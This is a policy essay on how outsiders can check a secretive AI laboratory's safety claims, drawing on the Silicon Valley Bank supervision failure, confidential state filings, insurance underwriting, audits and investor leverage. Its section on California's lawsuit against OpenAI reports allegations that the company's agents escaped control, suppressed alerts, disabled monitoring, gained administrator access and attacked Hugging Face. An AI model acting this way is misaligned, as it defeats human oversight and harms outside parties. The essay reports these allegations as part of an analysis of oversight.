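Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets. It served mainly technology companies and their investors, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Together, these were about 85 per cent of its deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

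The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers had. Twelve required immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019. The review's chronology shows that supervisors knew a lot about the bank's problems but acted slowly.

| Date | What supervisors found or decided |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as "strong" |
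| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, but decided they lacked the support to downgrade the bank's governance |
| May 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Rated governance deficient, and soon began drafting an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Found the bank's interest-rate models unreliable, and planned another downgrade |
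| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| February 2023 | Named the bank in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board as having significant safety risks |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed, with the enforcement agreement still in draft |

Depositors could have found the bond losses in the bank's published accounts, but they could not see any of the findings, ratings or warnings in the table. These are public now only because the Federal Reserve released material it normally keeps secret. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review justifies the release on the grounds that the failure was exceptional.

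The review puts the main blame on the bank's managers and board, but it also faults the supervisors, who kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus while the bank deteriorated. Supervisory staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. They were also reluctant to overturn a recent good rating. Supervisors' scheduled hours on the bank fell by over 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, even though the bank was growing fast.

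In the House Oversight Committee's *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), a witness argued that supervisors had been assertive enough, but about processes and minor risks instead of those that caused the bank to fail. The list of open findings gives this argument some support. About 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems and data, while six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk as early as 2020 but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022.

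The two explanations are compatible. The review also has limits, because Federal Reserve staff wrote it in less than seven weeks and were judging their own institution, although they had not supervised SVB themselves. The Federal Reserve inspector general's separate *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that managers had pursued growth without adequate controls.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access, legal power and a long written record of problems, which is more than any AI auditor has today, and the bank still failed. Secrecy made it easier for the supervisors to delay, because nobody outside could ask why six liquidity findings were still open after 16 months. An AI authority that behaved the same way could collect a laboratory's incident reports for years without acting on them.

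Publishing those findings in 2021 might have forced the managers to act, or it might have started the run sooner. This dilemma is much milder for AI, because revealing that a laboratory's controls are deficient does not make its model more dangerous, provided the announcement leaves out details that would help a thief. An AI authority could therefore publish its verdict and keep the evidence secret. It could also automatically announce the existence of any serious finding that the laboratory has not fixed within, say, six months, so that publication would not depend on an official's willingness to confront the laboratory.

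### What AI developers file now

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls California's SB 53, passed in 2025, the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This duty does not depend on a release, so it could in principle apply to a laboratory that sells nothing, if the laboratory is large enough for the law to cover.

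The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The staff receive only the developer's summary of its assessment, and the law gives them no power to inspect the laboratory or test its models. Nobody routinely verifies what the developer wrote. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If the state caught one false statement in ten (an invented rate), the expected penalty for lying would be at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company worth billions.

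Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to send a safety report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report sets out the risks, the test results and the developer's reasons for finding the remaining risk acceptable. The Office's staff read the full report, and the public gets a summary at most.

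The European report can be checked more thoroughly than California's summary. The AI Act, the law behind the Code, lets the Office demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer for misleading information. The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, although it allows exceptions. But the report is due when a developer puts a model on the European market, which the secret laboratory may never do.

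Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to the same paper. This reduces the need for officials who can test models, but it brings back the problem of developers choosing their own auditors.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. In a 31-page filing, the state alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and made misleading statements about safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that this violated its Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri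 replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge every major laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta's office had already cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays this account from Politico. The agreement evidently did not prevent the breach. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

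IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. A filing on claim B should include this kind of count.

Press accounts of the suit omit when OpenAI gave the state this figure and whether its SB 53 summaries had included any of the incidents. If the state learned the figure only after Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, its regular channels had missed most of the problem. If it had known for longer, officials had information that the public lacked. OpenAI may also have discovered many of the incidents only in its review after the breach, in which case no earlier filing could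 have included them.

OpenAI had already published some of the suit's other material, such as its discovery that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It further alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If the case continues, the two sides will have to exchange relevant documents, and the state will be able to check these claims against OpenAI's internal records. The public may see only some of those records, since courts can seal trade secrets and the parties can settle.

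Bonta alleges that the full extent of the violations is still unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. If he is right, a binding agreement and a subpoena were not enough to give the state complete information. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively and will continue to do so.

The requested civil penalties would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The court could instead count, for example, each misleading statement. The state has also asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either order would matter far more than the penalties.

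### Can officials be trusted with the filings?

A laboratory could reasonably doubt that an emergency-services office can judge an assessment of advanced AI. California is trying to build the expertise. Jenner & Block reported in 2025 that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", and The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* describes a new AI oversight programme in his office. An authority can also assign outside auditors and focus on checking their work. SVB's failure suggests that expertise is necessary but not sufficient, because its supervisors had understood and documented many of its weaknesses.

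Political pressure is harder to remove. In August 2026, banks were still lobbying for tighter limits on when supervisors may downgrade them, and possibly for an end to management ratings (Hill, 2026, *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*). A poor management rating was one of the few strong warnings SVB's supervisors gave before the bank failed. AI developers are richer than most banks, and California's budget depends partly on them. An August report found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). California still sued OpenAI, which is some evidence that officials can resist such pressure.

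Giving several authorities the power to act also helps, because a company then has to persuade all of them to stay quiet. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were pressing OpenAI for answers about the breach. But a leak would become more likely if every authority held a copy of the company's secrets.

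Leaks from government are a danger. In 2025 the OCC discovered that an intruder had been reading its staff's email, including highly sensitive information about the finances of banks it supervised. In July 2026 the OCC and two other agencies announced new procedures that let examiners read the most sensitive documents at the bank instead of copying them to government computers, though the bank still cannot refuse to show them. The agencies did not name an incident as the reason for the change, but Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* suggests that the email breach may have been part of it.

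The agencies also promised to tell banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours. Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas banks have a binding duty to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours. The secret laboratory could reasonably ask for an enforceable version. It could also keep its evidence on its own premises and file only the signed attestation and a hash of the evidence. Officials could visit to read the files and use the hash to check whether anyone had changed them since the filing. A thief who broke into the authority's computers would then find only the attestation and the hash.

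The laboratory may worry most that the government wants the capability for itself. An intelligence agency could use a model that breaks into well-defended networks. A truthful filing that supports claim A would not interest the agency, since it reports that the model cannot do this. The danger comes when a later model passes the hacking test and the laboratory has to report the result, because officials who ought to tell the laboratory to stop might prefer to buy access to the model.

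The best reply is to separate the roles. The law could require laboratories to file with an authority that has no use for the capability, forbid that authority to share the filings with agencies that do, and require it to publish any decision to let a laboratory continue. These rules would help against ordinary temptation, but a government that considered the model vital to national security could change them. Keeping the evidence at the laboratory would not help much either, because the government would already know from the filing that the capability exists and who has it.

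## Insurers as confidential assessors

The secret laboratory could show its evidence privately to an insurer and buy cover against the harm it claims to have prevented. The insurer has a financial reason to judge the danger accurately, because it loses money on claims if its estimate is too low and loses the customer to a rival if its estimate, and therefore its price, is too high. Bank supervisors on a salary and auditors on a flat fee lack this incentive, since they are paid the same even if they overlook a problem.

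*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for using insurers in this way. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. His co-authors include people from established insurers, universities and AI developers.

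### From application to claim

Underwriters decide whom to insure, at what price and on what terms. They start with what the applicant privately discloses. Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters ask how much an AI system can do without human approval, what its incident logs contain, who manages its risks and what authority that person has. The secret laboratory's answers would cover much of claim B, that its internal controls work. But applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so underwriters also need tests.

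Some tests run the system under the conditions it will normally face, to estimate how often it fails. In red teaming, testers try to make it fail as badly as they can, to estimate roughly how much one failure could cost. Trout and colleagues suggest charging meaningfully lower premiums to applicants who give testers deeper access. A laboratory could still withhold its training methods from the underwriter, but it would pay a higher premium every year.

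The underwriter then sets a price. In a slightly simplified form, Trout and colleagues' formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin).

Suppose an incident costs $2 million on average, the system causes one incident per million tasks, and it does 500,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is $1 million. The underwriter might take off 20 per cent for good safeguards, add 50 per cent because the system works in a risky field, and add another 20 per cent for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. That makes $1.44 million, and a 10 per cent profit margin brings the premium to $1.6 million. (All these figures are invented.)

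The policy also lists exclusions, which are losses the insurer will not pay for, and conditions, such as repeating the tests every quarter and keeping detailed logs. The conditions matter for claim B because they give the insurer a reason to keep checking after the first inspection.

The last step comes after an accident, when a claims adjuster compares the logs with what the laboratory wrote in its application. If the laboratory lied or let its controls lapse, the insurer may refuse to pay. This gives the laboratory a good reason to be honest, but it also gives the insurer less reason to inspect carefully beforehand, since it can look for false answers later and deny the claim. Inspecting beforehand would be better for victims because it might prevent the accident.

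### What outsiders can infer from a policy

Insurers cover bad drivers at a higher price, and they may do the same for unsafe laboratories, so a policy is weak evidence of safety. If insurers would accept 90 per cent of safe laboratories and 60 per cent of unsafe ones (again invented figures), a reader who is 50 per cent confident that a laboratory is safe should become only 60 per cent confident on learning that it is insured.

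Outsiders can learn more from the limit, which is the most that the insurer will pay. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). But an insurer can pass much of a large risk on to other insurers, so outsiders would also want to know how much of it the assessing insurer kept.

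The premium seems to be the most informative figure because it should rise with the danger, but companies rarely publish their premiums, and an outsider who saw one could easily misread it. If the insurer charges more for worse controls, the premium can work as a separating signal, because an unsafe laboratory pays more for the same cover. Trout gives typical cyber insurance premiums as 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. For catastrophic AI risks, he expects insurers to refuse cover, fill it with exclusions or demand more than 10 per cent. An outsider might take a 10 per cent premium to mean that the insurer expected a catastrophe every ten years. But the insurer might think the chance was far smaller and charge heavily because it did not know how far to trust its own estimate.

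A liability insurer also cares about what its client must pay in court, which can differ from the harm the client causes. Sometimes the cheapest way to reduce those payments is to hire lawyers and avoid creating written records. Trout and colleagues see evidence of this in cyber insurance, where companies have suppressed investigation findings that might show negligence. An insurer that favored this approach would be a poor confidential assessor, since it might prefer that nobody test for the danger at all.

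The evidence that insurers reduce harm is mixed. Trout finds that insurance seems to have made companies more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but sometimes less careful about small, frequent pollution. According to a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, cyber losses at insured German businesses rose by about 70 per cent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 per cent. This suggests that insurance may help, but careful companies may also be more likely to buy it.

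### Nuclear power

The most relevant precedent is American nuclear power, where insurers have used confidential safety evidence for decades. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped a reactor owner's liability to the public after an accident. Owners now buy $500 million of private liability cover for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the excess by paying "retrospective premiums" after the accident. The standard policy for this second layer, in the federal regulations (eCFR), includes a bond for these premiums. The whole pool exceeds $16 billion.

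American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which sells the liability cover, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants. Trout explains that ANI adjusts each premium by an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on those inspections. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers damage to the plants themselves. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and insures essentially all American nuclear utility property, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

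The utilities also have their own confidential assessor, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced people into plants and rates what they find. It shares the results with the utilities' executives but not with the public.

Nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent on the basis of engineering safety reports, according to Trout and colleagues, who rely on a 2023 study by Gudgel. This shows that confidential findings can change a premium substantially. It is better evidence on prices than the common claim that some plants pay more because of their INPO ratings, but it does not show that an INPO rating changed a premium. Even a 40 per cent difference may not have mattered much to a utility. On a hypothetical premium of $1 million, it would be $400,000,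 which is very little compared with the cost of shutting down a reactor.

Other features of the system probably did more than the discounts. According to the eCFR, the insurance rules apply to everyone who holds or seeks a licence to operate a reactor, so an owner cannot decline cover and keep operating. The NRC can also act against a dangerous plant whatever its insurer thinks. And because the owners share the largest losses, each has a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. Trout thinks this peer pressure helps explain why most of the best examples of insurers acting like regulators are mutuals.

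It also helped that reactors are impossible to hide and that utilities had few secrets from one another, since most sold electricity in different regions. AI developers compete directly, so if they formed a mutual, the secret laboratory's rivals would own its insurer, and the laboratory would hardly want them to read its inspection reports. The mutual could employ independent engineers and show its members only a rating, but members would then find it harder to tell another member exactly what to fix.

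A mutual also has limited money. The ratings agency AM Best warned that NEIL could come under financial stress after two losses at its full limit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*.

### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Most insurance coverage of AI is still unintended. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 lay in policies that neither mentioned nor excluded AI. A laboratory that truthfully announces it is insured may therefore have bought its policy from an underwriter who never asked about its models.

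Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. Their definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which probably describes every model the secret laboratory would train. American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed.

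A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls and is billed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Unlike SOC 2, it requires a system to reach set scores in technical tests repeated every quarter.

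In February 2026 the voice software company ElevenLabs obtained an AIUC policy that covers financial losses from an AI agent's false statements and from leaked data, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Established insurers back the policy, so the company that writes the standard may not be the one that pays the claims. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* quotes AIUC's chief executive on leading insurers' confidence in the approach, but he has a commercial interest in promoting it, and a few years of claims would be better evidence.

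This cover is for products that go wrong, and it would be a mistake to read it as a judgement about catastrophe.

| | Cover for product failures | Cover for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An agent invents a refund policy or leaks a customer's records | A stolen or escaped model disables power grids |
| Main buyer | A company that sells or uses AI agents | A developer of the most capable models |
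| Past losses to learn from | Few, but growing quickly | Almost none |
| State of the market in mid-2026 | Stand-alone policies with limits up to $50 million | Mostly proposals for mutuals, special bonds and government support |

AIUC-1 is for companies that deploy AI agents and has no controls for the developers of the underlying models, so it does not cover a secret laboratory building such models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in a failure of an underlying model, because three developers supply over 80 per cent of the business market and one defect could affect thousands of customers. Trout wrote in December 2025 that meaningful cover for the catastrophic risks of frontier AI was unavailable and would remain so without intervention. In July 2026 he and his co-authors still described such cover as something the industry had to build.

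### A $100 billion harm and a $500 million policy

Even if a developer found an insurer, the policy limit would distort the assessment. Suppose a laboratory has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

If the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's expected payment is

0.001 × $500 million = $500,000 a year.

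This is the pure premium, the price before costs and profit. The insurer bears only half a per cent of the expected harm, so its financial incentive to reduce the risk is proportionally small. A safety programme that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm, making it well worth the cost to society. But the insurer would save only $250,000, so any discount it could offer would fall far short of the programme's cost.

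The limit also restricts how much inspection is worth paying for. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that the most basic level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so one audit could use up the whole pure premium. A sensible insurer might still pay for it, because if the true risk were 1 per cent, its expected loss would be $5 million. But it would have little reason to pay for the years of close examination a sceptic would want.

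The laboratory has a similar problem. If its assets are worth $10 billion, it cannot pay for the other $90 billion of a $100 billion harm, and economists call it "judgment-proof" for that part. A $500 million policy does not change this, and it could make the laboratory slightly less careful because the insurer would pay the first $500 million.

The insurer cannot use past losses to check whether 0.1 per cent is the right figure. Suppose five laboratories operate for ten years. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe at each is 0.1 per cent, the chance that none occurs is about 95 per cent, but if the risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 61 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence for the lower figure, and the AI models would have changed greatly by then. Insurers would have to estimate the risk from tests and models of how accidents happen, as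 they do for nuclear power.

Insurance usually works because customers' losses are mostly independent. If an insurer sells $10 million policies to 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a full claim, it expects to pay $100 million a year and, if the claims are independent, will rarely pay more than $200 million. If all the companies depend on one model that fails once a century on average, the expected yearly payout is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion at once when the model fails. The secret laboratory's insurer could face the same problem even though the laboratory has no customers. If the laboratory's model escaped and attacked a thousand companies, many of them might hold cyber policies from the same insurer.

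Because of this, insurers need a lot of spare capital, which makes it even harder to infer the risk from the price. Catastrophe bonds, for example, require investors to put up all the money in advance. If investors wanted an extra 5 per cent a year (an invented rate) to risk $500 million, the cover would cost $25 million a year, or 50 times the pure premium, even if everyone agreed on the probability.

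### Why a laboratory without customers would buy cover

Companies often buy insurance because their customers insist on it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do the same by requiring explicit cover for AI risks from the frontier developers they buy from. A laboratory that sells nothing can ignore such a rule. Its investors might ask for insurance to protect their money, and its directors might want cover for lawsuits against them personally, but neither policy would necessarily compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The laboratory would also have little financial reason to insure against the largest harms, because bankruptcy would let it avoid those losses.

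The laboratory might still buy cover voluntarily to support its safety claims. The policy would be weak evidence unless it came from an independent insurer, had a high limit and covered the dangers in claims A and B. The laboratory could publish the limit, the exclusions and the share of the risk that the insurer kept, and agree that the insurer would announce any cancellation. A rival would learn almost nothing from this about how the laboratory trains its models.

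Mandatory insurance could reach a laboratory that would not do this voluntarily, but its effect depends heavily on how the law is designed. Trout compares two versions. In the first, the law requires many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, and allows broad exclusions. Insurers would spread their effort over many small policies, and the biggest developers would satisfy the law through captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A captive cannot judge its parent independently, so the public would learn nothing from its policies.

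Trout prefers a much narrower rule. Only the few developers at the frontier would need cover, and only for specified catastrophic risks, but with much higher limits. They could not use their own captive insurers. He hopes this would lead to a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual.

Shared losses would give such a mutual a much stronger interest in safety. Suppose five developers each pledge up to $10 billion after a catastrophe at any of them, and each has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing one. The pool could pay $50 billion, and its expected payment for one developer's accidents would be $50 million a year, a hundred times the figure under the $500 million policy. Each developer would also expect to pay $40 million a year for accidents at the other four, which would give it a good reason to care how they behave. The pledges would have to be collectable, though, and a catastrophe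 could ruin the whole industry's value on the day the money was due. A small laboratory might be unable to pledge that much.

A single insurer would have less reason to win business by being lenient, but it might still prefer low standards. Where courts judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, better safety practices raise the standard that every client must meet. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), he proposed strict but limited liability that would also cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Covering these near misses would give the insurer more to learn from, since they should be much more common than catastrophes.

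The secret laboratory's duty to insure would have to begin with training or internal use, just as a reactor owner must insure when it is licensed to operate, not when it first sells electricity. An insurer could then stop the work by refusing cover, which would give claim C, the promise to stop, some outside enforcement. This would also give one insurer a great deal of power, and the laboratory's rivals might own that insurer, so the laboratory should have a right to appeal to a public authority. That authority would also have to find anyone who trained a model without cover, since insurers inspect only those who apply.

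## Developers that refuse voluntary checks

Insurers inspect only the laboratories that apply for cover, and auditors examine only those that agree to an audit. A laboratory with no published audit may never have been offered one, may have refused one, or may have withdrawn from one when the findings were unfavourable. A laboratory with a published audit may have agreed to it only on terms that could not harm the laboratory. Outsiders should draw different conclusions in each of these four cases.

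### Four kinds of missing evidence

The few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide have mostly worked with companies whose models people already use. A small laboratory may never have heard from one, which is no evidence either way about its safety. This excuse becomes less convincing with time, because a laboratory with billions of dollars can easily contact an auditor itself. SSI does not appear to have said whether any evaluator has approached it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it belongs in this group or the next.

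The meaning of a refusal depends on the terms the laboratory turned down. A careful laboratory might well refuse an auditor who wanted to take the training code off-site. It is much harder to think of a good reason to refuse one who offered to work on the laboratory's own machines and never look at the training method. Evaluators could help readers interpret refusals by publishing the terms they offered.

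Some laboratories accept an audit but keep it too short or too shallow to find much. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Developers can attribute some of this hurry to a launch date. The secret laboratory has no launch date, so if it gave an auditor only four days, readers could reasonably assume that it wanted a short audit.

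Leaving after bad findings is the most damaging of the four, provided that outsiders hear about it. Here are some invented figures for a reader who starts out 50 per cent confident that a laboratory is safe:

| What the laboratory did | Safe laboratories that would end up here | Unsafe laboratories that would | Reader's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received no offer | 70% | 70% | 50% |
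| Declined a reasonable offer | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Accepted harmless terms and passed | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Left a serious audit after seeing the findings | 5% | 40% | 11% |

If the contract allows a silent exit, the reader sees no report and cannot distinguish the last case from the first two. An evaluator could separate them without revealing anyone's methods by keeping a public list of the laboratories it has offered its standard terms, with the date of each offer and the answer.

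### Reluctant and indifferent laboratories

In the earlier disclosure example, a laboratory's reward was equal to the safety level that outsiders expected of it. That may describe a company that lives on its customers' trust, but a laboratory with plenty of money and nothing to sell may care much less. Let *w* be the weight that it puts on outsiders' belief. A laboratory with safety level *x* now gets *wx* − *c* if it proves its level at a cost of *c*. If all laboratories below *x*\* stay silent, each of them gets *wx*\*/2. The laboratory exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so

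*wx*\* − *c* = *wx*\*/2, which gives *x*\* = 2*c*/*w*.

With *c* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.25, the formula gives a threshold of 1.6. No laboratory discloses, because the scale stops at 1. Even the safest laboratory would get 0.05 from disclosing and 0.125 from staying silent. If a confidential audit cuts *c* to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.4, and every laboratory above that level discloses.

These laboratories were reluctant, but they agreed to disclose once an audit with a lower *c* let them keep their secrets. The same audit would not persuade an indifferent laboratory. If *w* is 0.05, the threshold is 2 even with that audit, and *c* would have to fall below 0.025 before even the safest laboratory disclosed. If *w* is zero, no laboratory will disclose at any *c* above zero. Better audits, sealed computers and zero-knowledge proofs all lower *c*, so they can do little to persuade a developer that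 does not care what people think of it.

An indifferent laboratory's silence is also poor evidence that it is dangerous. When no laboratory discloses, the silent ones have an average safety level of 0.5, which is what outsiders assumed at the start. The silence therefore gives outsiders no reason to trust the laboratory more or less than they already did.

Outsiders can still get such a laboratory to disclose by penalizing silence. Suppose a laboratory that stays silent suffers a loss *L*, such as a cancelled contract, a withheld delivery of chips or a fine. The threshold becomes 2(*c* − *L*)/*w*. Once *L* is larger than *c*, every laboratory does better by disclosing, however little it cares about its reputation. The practical question is who could impose such a loss.

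### The White House Accord

The American government has so far preferred to ask developers for commitments rather than impose requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

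The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the accord's text, which describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team make sure this monitoring works. It should also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

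The accord's clause on outside auditors suits claim B, that the laboratory's internal controls work. The accord also usefully covers training, which brings in unreleased models. But an auditor could confirm that the controls operate as intended without assessing whether their design is adequate or what the model can do. The clause lets the company choose its auditor and does not specify what the auditor may see or publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common testing method.

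Nobody can enforce the accord's commitments. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* includes criticism from a former official who negotiated binding agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. The official notes that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The text is slightly firmer than this criticism suggests, since it ends by stating that the companies are "committed to doing this", but it contains no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the document allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

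The accord has had some effect, since in November OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under it. But the signatories are large companies with products and reputations to protect, so their *w* was already fairly high.

SSI did not sign Trump's "super intelligence" accord and does not appear to have joined any other voluntary scheme for outside checks. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names several people who attended the White House meeting without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and AMD's Lisa Su. Nobody from SSI is on that list, but the list is incomplete. Thinking Machines Lab, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati and has raised $2 billion, did not sign either.

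### Who has leverage

Nvidia signed the accord, and it has more influence over SSI than most outsiders do because it is a major investor in the company and supplies its computers, including the Vera Rubin platform named in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). But the accord makes each company responsible for "its own technology", so it does not call for Nvidia to set conditions for the laboratories it funds or supplies.

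An investor could still make its funding conditional on audits. For example, it could pay $5 billion in five equal instalments and release each one only after an independent auditor had reported. A laboratory that refused an audit would risk losing $1 billion to avoid a cost of perhaps $1 million. Even if it feared that the audit would leak something valuable, its loss from refusing (*L*) would probably be larger than the cost of accepting (*c*).

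However, investors compete with one another. SSI's total reported funding has reached $8 billion, according to The Economist's figures in Singh, and a laboratory in such demand can take money from whoever asks the fewest questions. An investor also profits if the laboratory reaches superintelligence first, so it may not want an audit that slows the work down. An investor that learns something alarming also has a reason to keep quiet until it has sold its shares. The contract would therefore have to let the auditor publish its conclusion, not just send it to the investor.

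Suppliers of computing power are harder to replace than investors. A laboratory can find another investor in a week, but few companies can provide thousands of leading chips. A cloud company that rents out its machines can end the service if the laboratory dismisses its auditor, whereas a company that sells chips can do little after delivery except refuse to sell the next generation. A supplier that also owns shares in its customer, as Nvidia does, would damage its own investment by cutting the customer off. It might also be tempted to treat the laboratories it part-owns more leniently, so any audit condition should be the same for every large customer.

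Insurers have leverage only over a laboratory that wants cover or is legally required to buy it. Government buyers are similarly limited. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits from the AI developers they buy from, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. This could persuade a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon, but not one that sells nothing. For that company, a government would have to attach the audit requirement to something the company needs, such as a permit for a new data centre.

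### How a law can miss a laboratory with no products

A law requiring these checks would remove developers' option to refuse. However, lawmakers who want to spare small companies often base coverage on revenue or releases, which would exempt a rich laboratory with nothing on sale.

Illinois's SB 315 requires the yearly outside audit that the secret laboratory is avoiding, but only for "large frontier developers". California uses the same term in SB 53, where it depends partly on a developer's annual gross revenue, according to the statutory definitions reproduced by CounselStack. If Illinois measures size the same way, a laboratory with no revenue could train the most powerful model in the country without having to be audited. California's revenue test also weakens its rule on confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which would otherwise be well suited to the secret laboratory.

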